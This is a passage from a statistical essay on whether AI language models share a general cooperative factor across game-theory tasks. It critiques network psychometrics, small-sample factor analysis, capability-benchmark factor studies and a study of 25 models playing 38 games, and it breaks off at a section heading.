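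where S is the observed correlation matrix. The first two terms measure fit. The third is the lasso penalty, here applied to edges instead of loadings, and a larger w removes more of them. Golino and Epskamp built a method for counting dimensions on this, called exploratory graph analysis:

1. Compute the correlations between the games.
2. Run the graphical lasso with 100 values of w and keep the network with the lowest extended Bayesian information criterion. This is −2 × log-likelihood + E × (ln N + 4γ × ln p), where E is the number of edges and γ sets how strongly the criterion favours sparse networks.
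3. Search the network for communities, which are groups of games with strong edges among themselves. The usual algorithm, walktrap, simulates short random walks that follow strong edges more often than weak ones. It merges games whose walks lead to similar places.
4. Read each community as one dimension.

Walktrap produces a series of groupings of the games, and the analyst keeps the one with the highest modularity. Modularity is the share of edge weight that lies inside the groups, minus the share expected if the edges were placed at random. Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, point out that this rule is biased against finding a single dimension. When all games form one group, both shares are 1 and the modularity is zero, so any division that does even slightly better than chance scores higher.

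A later version of the method corrects this by adding four simulated indicators that load 0.70 on a factor of their own. In the ten-game example, modularity is then about 0.40 with the games kept together and 0.26 with them split into two groups of five.

*Estimating the Stability of Psychological Dimensions via Bootstrap Exploratory Graph Analysis* (Christensen and Golino, 2021) added a check on stability. The analyst draws many new samples of the original size, for example 500, either by resampling the rows with replacement or by simulating data from the observed correlations, and repeats the whole analysis on each. Structural consistency is the share of samples in which a dimension reappears with exactly the same indicators. Item stability is the share in which a given indicator is assigned to its original dimension.

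A resample of 25 models contains only about 16 different ones on average, so each repetition has even less information than the original analysis. A result can also be stable but wrong, as when the lasso removes every edge in all 500 resamples even though the true network has some.

### Comparisons with parallel analysis

Golino and Epskamp simulated 32,000 datasets of yes-or-no items, with two or four factors and 100 to 5,000 units. Cosemans and colleagues simulated 100 or 1,000 units with 20 indicators and three factors, and added many minor factors to make the data more realistic. Neither study included data with one factor. Markos and Tsigilis (2024), in *Dimensionality assessment in ordinal data*, tested the corrected version of the method on one-factor data, but their smallest samples had 300 units. The table shows how often each method found the right number of factors at each study's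 smallest sample size.

| Study | Simulated data | Units | Parallel analysis | Exploratory graph analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golino and Epskamp | Two factors correlating at 0.7, 5 indicators each | 100 | 64% | 67% |
| Golino and Epskamp | Two factors correlating at 0.7, 10 indicators each | 100 | 90% | 58% |
| Golino and Epskamp | Four factors correlating at 0.5, 5 indicators each | 100 | 18% | 50% |
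| Cosemans and colleagues | Three uncorrelated factors, communalities 0.2 to 0.4 | 100 | 7% | 33% |
| Cosemans and colleagues | Three uncorrelated factors, communalities 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 97% | 96% |
| Markos and Tsigilis | One factor, 5 indicators, loadings 0.35 to 0.50 | 300 | 99% | 97% |
| Markos and Tsigilis | One factor, 10 indicators, loadings 0.35 to 0.50 | 300 | 99% | 41% |

The network method does best when there are several correlated factors with few indicators each, a case in which parallel analysis tends to miss factors. With enough models, the network method could therefore help separate two related kinds of cooperativeness. Parallel analysis is clearly better for a single weak factor.

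The last two rows fit the formula for partial correlations. With loadings around 0.43, indicators correlate at about 0.18. The edges are then about 0.12 with five indicators but only 0.07 with ten, which is close to the standard error of about 0.06 with 300 units. With loadings of 0.65 or more, both methods were right every time.

These samples are all far larger than the number of frontier models. The smallest samples in Christensen and Golino's simulation had 250 units, and they derived their guidelines for item stability only from samples of 1,000.

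### Forty-five edges and 25 models

A network of ten games has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible edges, each with its own parameter, while a one-factor solution has 20 parameters in all. Epskamp and colleagues mention a general rule of at least one observation per network parameter, which would require at least 45 models for the edges alone. They add that estimates are still unstable at that ratio.

Each edge is also harder to estimate than an ordinary correlation, because holding the other games fixed uses up information. On Fisher's z scale, the standard error of a partial correlation is

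1 / √(N − (p − 2) − 3)

With ten games and 25 models, the standard error is 1/√14, or 0.27, which is three times the edge of 0.09. The next table again assumes that all games correlate at 0.3. Its last column gives the number of independent models needed for an 80% chance of detecting one particular edge.

| Games | Possible edges | One-factor parameters | Strength of each edge | Standard error, 25 models | Models needed |
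|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 320 |
| 10 | 45 | 20 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 1,010 |
| 20 | 190 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 3,600 |
| 38 | 703 | 76 | 0.03 | cannot be computed | 12,200 |

Detecting an ordinary correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 models, but parallel analysis can find the factor with 25 because the first eigenvalue combines all 45 correlations. If the models share developers and are equivalent to 12.8 independent ones, the standard error of an edge rises to about 0.75, which makes the estimate too imprecise to be useful.

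The graphical lasso makes the edges less noisy, but at this sample size it tends to do so by deleting them. Suppose that all 45 observed correlations are exactly 0.3. The lasso then keeps either every edge or none, since all the pairs are identical. Keeping them all improves the fit term of the information criterion by at most 48 points. At the usual starting value of γ = 0.5, the penalty for each edge is ln 25 + 2 × ln 10 = 7.8 points, or 352 for all 45, so the criterion selects the empty network.

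Exploratory graph analysis lowers γ when it finds unconnected games, but even at γ = 0 the penalty for the edges is 145 points, while they improve the fit by only 48. A one-factor solution improves the fit by the same amount with ten loadings, for a penalty of 32. By this criterion, the data support a general factor but no edges. The full network would score better than one with no edges only with about 110 models, or with 25 models whose scores correlate at about 0.57 or more.

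In real data, the correlations would scatter around 0.3, so a few edges might survive, most likely between the pairs whose correlations were highest by chance. An analyst could then interpret two or three of these pairs as separate kinds of cooperation.

Epskamp and colleagues demonstrated the problem using yes-or-no data from a network in which all edges were equally strong, which is mathematically equivalent to a single factor with interchangeable indicators. In the smaller samples, the lasso omitted many edges and gave others very different strengths. A method that assumes a few underlying dimensions recovered the structure better. When the true network was sparse, the lasso did well and the other method added many false edges. A sparse network estimated with the lasso is therefore little evidence that cooperation lacks a general factor.

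Having few models is less of a problem when the factor is strong. In Krakauer's data on 19 models and five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue was 4.50, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.88 if they are all equal. Each network edge would then be about 0.24, with a standard error of 0.28. No single edge would be clearly different from zero, but the criterion would still keep all ten. Krakauer uses "partial correlations" to mean the correlations left after removing the first component, which are not network edges.

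Analysts can also combine factor and network models. *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (2016) describes a method that keeps the factors and estimates a network among the parts of the scores that the factors don't explain. For cooperation games, the model could then include both a general factor and an edge between two games that share a payoff table. But the number of possible edges is the same as before, and the simulations of the related method, which estimates links between factors, used 100 to 2,500 units.

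### Reinforcement without a common cause

The case for networks rests on more than how well they count dimensions. Factor analysis can show that correlations are consistent with a general factor, but other mechanisms can produce the same correlations. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) compares intelligence to the condition of lakes. Suppose some lakes do better than others on every measure, from water quality to the diversity of plants and animals. A factor analysis would find a general factor, but biologists would not need to look for a single hidden property, because species and their surroundings affect one another.

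In their account, called mutualism, abilities start out undeveloped and uncorrelated, and each one helps the others grow:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ × (1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ × (sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ over the other abilities) / Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ its growth rate, and Kᵢ the limit it would reach alone (not the matrix K above). Mᵢⱼ is the influence of ability j on ability i. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + sum of Mᵢⱼxⱼ

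For cooperation, each x could be a disposition that a model acquires in training, such as keeping agreements or expecting good faith from others. Suppose there are ten dispositions, one for each game, their limits are uncorrelated and vary equally, and each disposition influences every other with a strength of 0.06. At the end of training, every pair of dispositions correlates at 0.30. A one-factor solution with loadings of 0.55 fits those correlations perfectly, although no common cause produced them.

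Even an unlimited number of models could not separate the two accounts by fit in this case. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) states the general result that equal mutual influences and a single factor with equal loadings imply the same covariance matrix. The influences can also be unequal or weak. According to *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, they can be sparse, and some can run in one direction only.

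In a third account, called sampling theory, different tests draw on overlapping sets of small, unrelated processes. Scores on two games might correlate because both games require the model to read a payoff table and predict a partner's move. Critics reply that some very narrow tests of human ability have high loadings on the general factor, which is hard to explain by overlap.

What a factor score means depends on which account is right. The 2017 paper contrasts a set of thermometers, whose readings are all caused by the temperature, with an economic index, which summarizes a situation without causing it. If cooperativeness is like temperature, a developer who changes it will change behaviour in every game. If it is like an index, the score may still predict how a model will play, but there is no single trait for the developer to change.

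### Evidence from training and development

Researchers have looked for mutual influence between human abilities by testing the same people more than once. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 were tested twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the result with 227 children aged 6 to 8. Their simulation indicated that such data could have favoured the rival accounts if those had been true.

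The equivalent for AI would use checkpoints from many separately trained models to test whether high cooperation in one game predicts later gains in another. Mutualism also implies that correlations between games grow during training. Critics have used this prediction against mutualism in people, arguing that the general factor of intelligence is stable from age three, though van der Maas and Kan dispute the premise. Checkpoints from a single training run can't show whether mutualism is correct, because everything that changes during the run will correlate.

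Experiments would provide stronger evidence, and van der Maas and colleagues call them the ideal way to show that one game influences another. A researcher could train copies of one base model to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, leave other copies alone, and test both groups on the other nine games. In the example with influences of 0.06, raising cooperation in one game by one standard deviation would eventually raise it in each of the others by about 0.12 standard deviations. With the standard deviation of 22 percentage points assumed earlier, that is about 2.5 points. If each group played each of the nine games 1,000 times, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.7 points, plus any variation between training runs.

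A small spillover would not decide the question, because training could act partly on a common factor and partly on the trained game alone. Comparing experiments that train on different games would be more informative. If a single factor connects the games, training on one can affect the others only through that factor, so the others should shift in proportion to their loadings, whichever game the researcher trained. In a network with unequal influences, the pattern of shifts would depend on the trained game. Training on the trust game might raise public goods contributions, for example, even if training on public goods did not increase trust.

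Timing could also help distinguish a common factor from mutual influences. A change in a common factor should appear in all the games at once, whereas the effects of mutual influences need further training to spread. In either case, the training prompts should not resemble those of the test games, or the models may carry over a learned response to the wording.

These experiments avoid the shortage of frontier models because a researcher can make as many copies of one base model as the budget allows. However, the researcher would need to repeat the experiments on base models from other developers.

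## Whether a factor survives removed models and larger samples

An analyst who cannot run training experiments can still check how much a factor depends on which models are in the table. The analyst can change the set of models, repeat the analysis and compare the loadings, or hide some of the scores and see whether the factor predicts them. Both checks reuse the same 25 models, so they provide little evidence about models outside the table, but they can show that a factor depends on one unusual model or one company's models.

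### Resampling models and developers

The bootstrap resamples the rows of the table with replacement. The analyst repeats the factor analysis on, say, 2,000 resampled tables, reverses the signs of any set of loadings that points the opposite way from the original, and takes the middle 95% of each loading's values as its interval.

These intervals are wide even in fairly large samples. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 configurations of frontier models (each one model at one reasoning setting) on twelve benchmarks. In a three-factor solution, the loading of GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, had a bootstrap interval from 0.44 to 0.99. With 25 models, the interval would be about twice as wide and cover nearly every positive value. Loadings on a single factor are more stable, but a loading of 0.6 would still have an interval from roughly 0.35 to 0.85.

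The bootstrap is a poor test of whether a factor exists. The first eigenvalue of a correlation matrix can never be below 1, so its bootstrap interval always looks like support for a factor. Resampling also duplicates rows, which adds chance correlation. For ten unrelated games and 25 models, the first eigenvalue averages about 2.2 in the original tables and roughly 2.7 in the bootstrap tables.

To allow for shared developers, the analyst can resample whole developers instead of single models. Five developers give only 126 different combinations, and about one draw in ten contains just one or two developers. The resulting intervals are also too narrow. For the mean of five developers with equal numbers of models, the bootstrap standard error is about 11% too small, and the interval does not account for the uncertainty in estimating that error from only five developers. A nominal 95% interval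 would contain the true value about 85% of the time. The interval is still worth computing, because if it is much wider than the one from resampling single models, the models are not independent.

Leaving out one model at a time requires no random draws. With 25 models there are 25 refits, and the most influential model is the one whose removal changes the loadings most. But if five similar models come from one developer, removing any one of them changes little because the other four remain. Suppose the average correlation among ten games is 0.42 with every model included, and removing all of one developer's models at a time, for each of five developers, gives 0.45, 0.40, 0.48, 0.38 and 0.12. Almost all the evidence for a common factor then comes from the fifth developer's models.

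The jackknife turns such results into a standard error:

standard error = √[(n − 1)/n × sum of (result without unit i − average of these results)²]

Here n is 5 and the standard error is 0.26, so the average correlation of 0.42 is compatible with zero. The factor could still be real. A company whose models cooperate in every game is what we would expect if there were a general cooperative factor, and removing that company also narrows the range of scores. But the evidence for the factor then comes from a single company.

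### Predicting a withheld game for withheld models

A factor that exists should predict scores that played no part in estimating it. For ten games and five developers, the check goes as follows:

1. Set aside every model from one developer.
2. Estimate the loadings from the remaining models.
3. Estimate each set-aside model's factor score from nine games, and use it to predict the score in the tenth.
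4. Compare the squared error with that of simply predicting the average of the remaining models.
5. Repeat for every game and every developer.

If all loadings equal λ and the analyst knows them exactly, the share of variance in the tenth game that the factor can predict is

λ² × S / (1 + S), where S = 9 × λ² / (1 − λ²)

This share is 60% for loadings of 0.8 and 24% for loadings of 0.55. A share of 24% means predictions and scores correlate at 0.49. With 25 independent models, the analyst could usually distinguish that correlation from zero in a single game, but with 12.8 effective models, the analyst usually could not. Pooling the ten games helps, though their errors are related because the same models play all of them.

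Prediction is less useful for finding a second factor in so few models. In the earlier population with two groups of five games, an average of the other nine games predicts 33% of the variance in the tenth, and the best weighting of both groups predicts 41%. With one game and 25 models, that 8-point gain has a standard error of about 9 points, and estimating a second set of loadings would remove some of the gain.

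With more models, the gain from using several factors instead of a simple average becomes visible. Zhu predicted each of four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work and the use of software tools, from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the predicted benchmark's scores, and three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055. This advantage held only for linear prediction methods. The simple average did better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

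The label "first factor" can be misleading. In the same exercise, the first factor in Zhu's three-factor solution alone explained only 11% of the variance in the withheld economic scores. Rotation had spread the general factor over three correlated factors, so none of them measured general ability on its own.

In each of 20 random splits, Krumdick and colleagues estimated the properties of the test questions from 55 models and then predicted how the other 10 would do on tasks those 10 had not attempted. Using only 16 answers from a new model, they predicted its accuracy on 112 withheld tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. A method with several dimensions predicted better than one with a single dimension. They did not split the models by developer, though, so a withheld model could be closely related to some of the 55.

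In both studies, other models' scores on the withheld task were available. A stricter test of a cooperative factor would be to compute every model's factor score before collecting any data on a new game. The new game would have no estimated loading, so the only prediction would be that models with higher factor scores cooperate more in it.

### One component in 19 models

In the main set of Krakauer's study of capability benchmarks, which had 19 models and five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variance, or 77% once the trend over release dates was removed. That trend, a straight line fitted to each benchmark, accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks.

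Krakauer then left out one model at a time and measured how far the first component turned, which was 1.9 degrees on average. Dropping DeepSeek V3 turned it the most, by 5.6 degrees, followed by GPT-4 at 3.4 and DeepSeek R1 at 3.2. With 22 models and without the benchmark of graduate-level science questions, dropping any one model turned the component by at most 0.2 degrees.

A turn of 5.6 degrees is small, equivalent to a congruence of 0.995. If the five loadings started out equal, it would spread them by about 10% of their average. Each single turn understates the sampling error because it comes from removing only one nineteenth of the data. Putting the turns into the jackknife formula gives a standard error of roughly 9 degrees, or a congruence of about 0.99. The formula assumes that the models are independent, but two of the three most influential ones come from DeepSeek, and Krakauer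 did not try leaving out all of a developer's models at once.

When models enter Krakauer's analysis in order of release, adding DeepSeek V3 turns the component by 6.4 degrees. This turn is smaller than the estimated sampling error of the component's direction, which is 9 degrees. It is also only slightly larger than the turn from dropping the same model once all the models are in, so one unusual model would be enough to explain it. Krakauer nevertheless calls this the most consequential result and reads it as a change in what general intelligence means for AI, from broad ability towards knowledge-heavy reasoning.

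### Periods with three and four models

Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* compares four periods, containing 3, 8, 7 and 4 models, on four benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance rises from 79% to 92%, then falls to 80% and 64%. The paper reports second eigenvalues of 1.24 in the first period and 1.88 in the last. Both are above the Kaiser criterion's cutoff of 1, and the paper describes them as suggestive of a second factor.

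With three models, arithmetic guarantees a second non-zero eigenvalue unless all the benchmarks space the models out in exactly the same proportions. Standardizing subtracts each benchmark's mean, so the three scores in every column add up to zero and any two of them determine the third. The table can therefore have at most two non-zero eigenvalues. With four benchmarks, these add up to 4, so the second is 4 minus the first.

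The 1.24 is also too large. If the first component accounts for 79% of a total of 4, only about 0.83 remains. The reported figure is 1.5 times that because the program divided by n to standardize the scores and by n − 1 to compute their correlations. Correcting for this also lowers the last period's 1.88 to 1.41. For the two middle periods, it gives 0.24 and 0.42, the values in the paper's appendix.

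Even the 79% is close to what chance would produce. With three models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component explains 72% of the variance on average, and the second eigenvalue averages 1.1. With four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% by chance, and the observed figure is 64%. The two outer periods therefore provide almost no evidence about how many factors there are.

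The two middle periods are more informative. In both, Krakauer's permutation test kept only the first component, with an eigenvalue of 3.66 against a cutoff of 2.44 for eight models and 3.21 against 2.56 for seven. The average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 between the two periods. Krakauer attributes this to developers specializing, but the fall is uncertain. For a single pair of benchmarks, a difference that large between samples of eight and seven models is less than one standard error. Later models' scores also bunch near the top of the older benchmarks, which can lower correlations without any change in how abilities are related.

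Krakauer acknowledges most of this and calls the paper's statistical conclusions provisional because of the small sample. The paper also says that the sample from the last period is too small for a permutation test and that the second factor in that period needs more data.

### Small studies beside large ones

Larger studies of capability benchmarks also find a strong first dimension. The table compares Krakauer's results with those of six other studies. Kearns reviews two of them, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). The other four include *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026).

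| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Variance on the first dimension | Further factors | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | none | parallel analysis |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | at least 58% | two | balance of fit and simplicity |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | – | seven | eigenvalues above 1, 85% of variance |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% | up to two | parallel analysis |
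| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | none | parallel analysis |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | none | parallel analysis |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | one | confirmatory analysis |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because some are for factors and others are for components, which give higher values. The 66% for Ilić and Gignac is the square of their average loading of 0.81, and the first component of the same data would account for at least 75% of the variance.

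Rotation also divided up a large common part in the study by Burnell and colleagues, which reports three factors that explain 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The first eigenvalue of a correlation matrix is at least the average row sum. The 27 tasks correlate at 0.56 on average, so that sum is 1 + 26 × 0.56 = 15.6, and the first dimension before rotation explains at least about 58% of the total variance of 27. One dimension therefore dominates in every study in the table for which a share is available.

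The studies that agree are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Haznitrama and colleagues took their scores from Artificial Analysis, as did Zhu, and several studies share popular benchmarks and models. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates in three ways, leaving 2,415, 1,599 or 591. The three sets gave very similar results, but the two smaller ones were subsets of the largest. The strictest method compared the models' names and sizes, so it could keep two fine-tunes of the same base model if their names differed enough.

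Adjusting for model size or release date weakens the first factor without removing it. According to Zhu's summary, Kearns found that the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after subtracting what model size predicts. Zhu adjusted for release date instead, and the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu had decided beforehand that a drop of 15 points would count as support for the hypothesis, and reported the 14.9-point drop as a failure.

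The estimate of that drop is imprecise, with a bootstrap interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Keeping one row per base model removed seven near-duplicates, leaving 89 of the 96 rows, and changed the drop by 9 points, to 24.1. A precise estimate would need more than 96 models, and with 25 the interval would be about twice as wide.

### Disagreement about further factors

Studies find between zero and seven additional factors, and the number does not stabilize as samples grow. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* finds three linked factors in more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks after controlling for shared base models. Haznitrama and colleagues find only one factor in 156 models.

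Much of the disagreement over the number of factors comes from the rules used to count them. Maimon and colleagues kept eigenvalues above 1 and required the factors to explain 85% of the variance. The eigenvalue rule alone would give about 18 factors for 60 models with unrelated scores on 44 tasks. Parallel analysis gives too few factors when the first one is strong. In Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue was 9.53, which leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven components. The second was 0.91, below the cutoff of 1.57, but it would have been about 0.4 if the remaining variance were pure noise. The larger observed value fits Zhu's finding that several factors predict withheld benchmarks better than one index, although near-duplicate configurations could also have raised it.

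To check the stability of their eight factors, Maimon and colleagues removed a random 30% of the models, five times, and every factor reappeared within 14 degrees of its original direction. These shifts understate the sampling error, because the reduced samples share all their models with the full one. When 70% of a sample remains, an estimate typically moves by about 65% of its standard error, so a shift of 14 degrees would correspond to a sampling error of around 21 degrees. Such a check can show that a solution doesn't depend on a few models, but it can't show that eight is the right number of factors.

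The samples also differ in ways that can create or hide factors. Of the 29 models in Burnell and colleagues' study, 21 came from OpenAI, Cohere and AI21. If the intraclass correlation within developers were 0.5, the 29 models would estimate a correlation about as precisely as 13 independent ones. Eight of the models had received instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning correlated 0.44 with scores on the reasoning factor and −0.50 with scores on the factor for predicting text. Including both tuned and untuned models could therefore have helped separate those two factors, and a sample of only chat models would lack that contrast.

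Burnell and colleagues advise caution about their three-factor solution. It fit poorly, with a comparative fit index of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, which they attribute to the small sample. Even a correct hypothesis can fit that badly with so few models, so the indices neither support nor refute the three factors. A second, Bayesian analysis grouped the tasks similarly, but it used the same 29 models, so it could not show whether the grouping would hold in a different sample.

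The capability studies probably make a general factor look easier to detect than it would be in cooperation games. Krakauer's five benchmarks correlate at about 0.88, and a factor that strong is easy to detect even with 19 models. Correlations between cooperation games might be weaker, closer to those in two older debates about general factors, one on groups of people and one on animals.

### A general factor in 40 groups

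In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups that do well on one task also do well on others. They gave 40 groups of three people five tasks, such as brainstorming and solving visual puzzles. The first component explained 43% of the variance and the second 18%. In random data of that size, the first component would explain more than about 35% in only one sample in twenty.

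They also tested whether the factor predicted results on a new task, a game of checkers against a computer. Groups' factor scores correlated at 0.52 with their results, while the average intelligence of their members correlated at only 0.19. With 40 groups, the interval for the 0.52 correlation runs from 0.25 to 0.72. In a second study, with 152 groups, the first component explained 44% of the variance.

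Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed the published data and concluded that support for a general factor was weak, partly because the factor explained little of the variance in many tasks. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) replied in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* with a much larger dataset, combining 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and again found evidence for a single factor. Woolley also co-wrote this study.

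Data from more groups could not fully resolve the dispute, because part of it is about how strong a factor has to be. If five tasks correlate equally and the first component carries 43% of the variance, the correlations are about 0.29 and the factor loadings about 0.54. Such a factor can be real and replicable yet leave 71% of the variance in each task unexplained. A few groups that make no effort on any task could also produce it, just as a few AI models that misread the instructions of every game could produce a "cooperative" factor.

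### General factors in small animal samples

Researchers have also reported general cognitive factors in animals. Ilić and Gignac cite studies of orangutans, dogs and deer, and *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to insects. In *Individual Differences in the Expression of a "General" Learning Ability in Mice* (Matzel and colleagues, 2003), 56 mice completed five learning tasks, and the first component accounted for 38% of the variance. The 95% cutoff from random data is about 32% for 56 animals but about 38% for 25, so the same result from 25 mice would have been borderline.

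*How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?* (Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues, 2020) pooled 555 correlations between cognitive tasks and reports an average of 0.185, with an interval from 0.087 to 0.287. The paper describes this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals and warns that component analysis can give spurious results when researchers misapply it.

If five tasks all correlate with each other at the average of 0.185, their first component explains 35% of the variance. With only 25 animals, the first component of five unrelated tasks would explain about a third by chance, so the size of the component alone is very weak evidence of a general factor.

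A defender of the general factor could reply that animal tests are noisy. If each task had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.37. Repeating a learning task many times to reduce the noise is hard, because the animal remembers the solution. An AI model can start every round with no memory of the last, so noise is a weaker explanation for low correlations between its games.

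## A worked case: 25 models in 38 games

Of the datasets discussed so far, Affonso's comes closest to what a test of a general cooperative factor needs. The April 2026 study includes ten cooperation games and three trust games, and the choices in every round are public. Affonso did not test for such a factor, but the published tables are detailed enough to try several of the calculations from earlier sections.

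The other 25 games involve coordination, fairness, strategic depth, competition, negotiation and risk. Most games last ten rounds. The prompt includes the rules, the number of rounds and the full history of play. It labels the options with neutral letters such as J and F, which the program draws at random for each trial and shuffles in each round.

The 25 models faced two different sets of opponents. Sixteen, mostly cheaper models, played each other, copies of themselves and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, with five trials of each combination. The other nine, frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, played only the scripted strategies, with one trial of each. The 51,906 trials cost $1,950 in total.

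### A component analysis of choice patterns

Affonso ran a principal component analysis on five measures of how each model chose in each game: entropy (how unpredictable the choices were), consistency, the first-round rate, the end-of-game shift, and the share of the most frequent choice. The first component accounted for 24.8% of the variance and the second for 10.1%. Affonso describes this as consistent with two dimensions, prosociality and strategic competence.

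These measures mostly leave out which option a model chooses. A model that cooperates in 90% of rounds and one that cooperates in 10% have the same entropy, 0.47 bits, and the same share for their most frequent choice, 90%. A component built from such measures gives similar scores to a model that nearly always cooperates and one that nearly always defects. The first-round rate may distinguish them in some games, but it is only one measure in five, and the analysis also mixes cooperation games with auctions and guessing games. A test of a cooperative factor needs one score per cooperation game, with higher scores always meaning more cooperation.

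The two components are still larger than noise alone would produce. Five measures in 38 games make 190 variables if every measure exists for every game. With 25 models there are only 24 components, so in random data each would explain 4.2% of the variance on average, and the largest would explain about 7.7% (the noise edge).

But the measures within a game are not independent. In a game with two options, for example, entropy is an exact function of the share of the most frequent choice. If three of the five measures in each game were interchangeable and the games had nothing in common, the noise edge would rise to about 10.0%, and the second component would hardly stand out. If all five were interchangeable, the edge would be 13.4%. The first component exceeds even that, so some models probably choose more repetitively than others across many games, which may be a real trait but is not cooperativeness.

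### Clustering by developer

The published cooperation rates are more useful. The averages below are simple means of those rates. The trust index runs from 0 to 1.

| Developer | Average cooperation rate | Average trust index | Models | Range of cooperation rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60.2% | 0.57 | 6 | 39.3–71.5% |
| Alibaba | 49.4% | 0.45 | 1 | one model only |
| Mistral | 37.5% | 0.50 | 1 | one model only |
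| Google | 35.3% | 0.44 | 6 | 8.3–56.8% |
| DeepSeek | 33.8% | 0.41 | 2 | 31.0–36.6% |
| OpenAI | 29.6% | 0.40 | 8 | 1.5–53.7% |
| Meta | 19.9% | 0.59 | 1 | one model only |

Affonso's summary gives lower averages for the three largest developers (55.2%, 28.3% and 32.2%), which do not follow from the rates for single models. It is also unclear whether the rates are averages over all ten cooperation games, as the supplement describes them, or prisoner's dilemma rates, as the first figure presents them. If the figure is right, the rates cannot show whether cooperation carries over from one game to another.

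Differences between developers account for 40% of the variance in the 25 rates. That is less impressive than it sounds, because seven arbitrary groups of these sizes would account for 25% on average. The usual test divides the variance between developers by the variance within them, each adjusted for its degrees of freedom:

F = 666 / 337 = 1.97

If developers did not differ, a ratio this large would still occur about 12% of the time. The corresponding intraclass correlation is 0.23, with a 95% interval from zero to about 0.74.

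With an intraclass correlation of 0.23, the 25 models give about as much information as 12 independent models for estimating a mean, and about as much as 20 for estimating the correlation between cooperation and another score that clusters equally strongly. If the intraclass correlation were at the upper end of its interval, the 20 would fall to about 7.

Most of this clustering comes from one company. Without Anthropic, F drops to 0.32, and the remaining six developers account for 11% of the variance among 19 models, less than the 28% expected by chance. Affonso also found that the wording of models' reasoning differed 1.33 times as much between developers as within them, but this ratio fell to 1.0 without Anthropic. The claim that a model's developer is the dominant predictor of its cooperation therefore depends heavily on four large Claude models with nearly identical rates.

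### Unequal opponents and unequal trials

The nine frontier models cooperated in 55% of rounds on average, and the other 16 in 30%. This split alone accounts for 36% of the variance in cooperation rates, almost as much as grouping the models by their seven developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have models in both groups, and each company's frontier models cooperated more than its other models, by 16 to 31 percentage points.

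Affonso suggests that larger models may have more capacity to represent cooperative norms. But the frontier models also had more cooperative opponents. Adding up the counts in the reciprocity table shows that their opponents had cooperated in the previous round 66% of the time, compared with 44% for the other models' opponents. Since most models return cooperation and punish defection, having more cooperative opponents raises their scores.

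A rough adjustment is to score every model as if its opponents had cooperated half the time:

adjusted rate = (rate after cooperation + rate after defection) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent defected, so its adjusted rate is 48.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5's is 36.8%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 32 points to 12, and the gap between the two groups from 25 to 11. The adjustment is approximate because it ignores the first round and any history before the previous round, but it suggests that more than half of frontier models' apparent advantage comes from their opponents. Clustering by developer stays the same, with F again about 2.0.

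Frontier models also have fewer trials, averaging 75 each compared with 437 for the other models. Seventy-five trials are enough to estimate an overall cooperation rate, but a factor analysis needs a score for each game. If the trials were spread evenly over ten games, a frontier model would have seven or eight per game and a standard error of up to 13 points, compared with about 4 points for the others. If the models' true cooperation rates in a game have a standard deviation of 20 points, the reliability of the scores would be about 0.70 for frontier models and 0.96 for the rest, so frontier models would add more noise to every correlation.

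### Two kinds of cooperation in the same games

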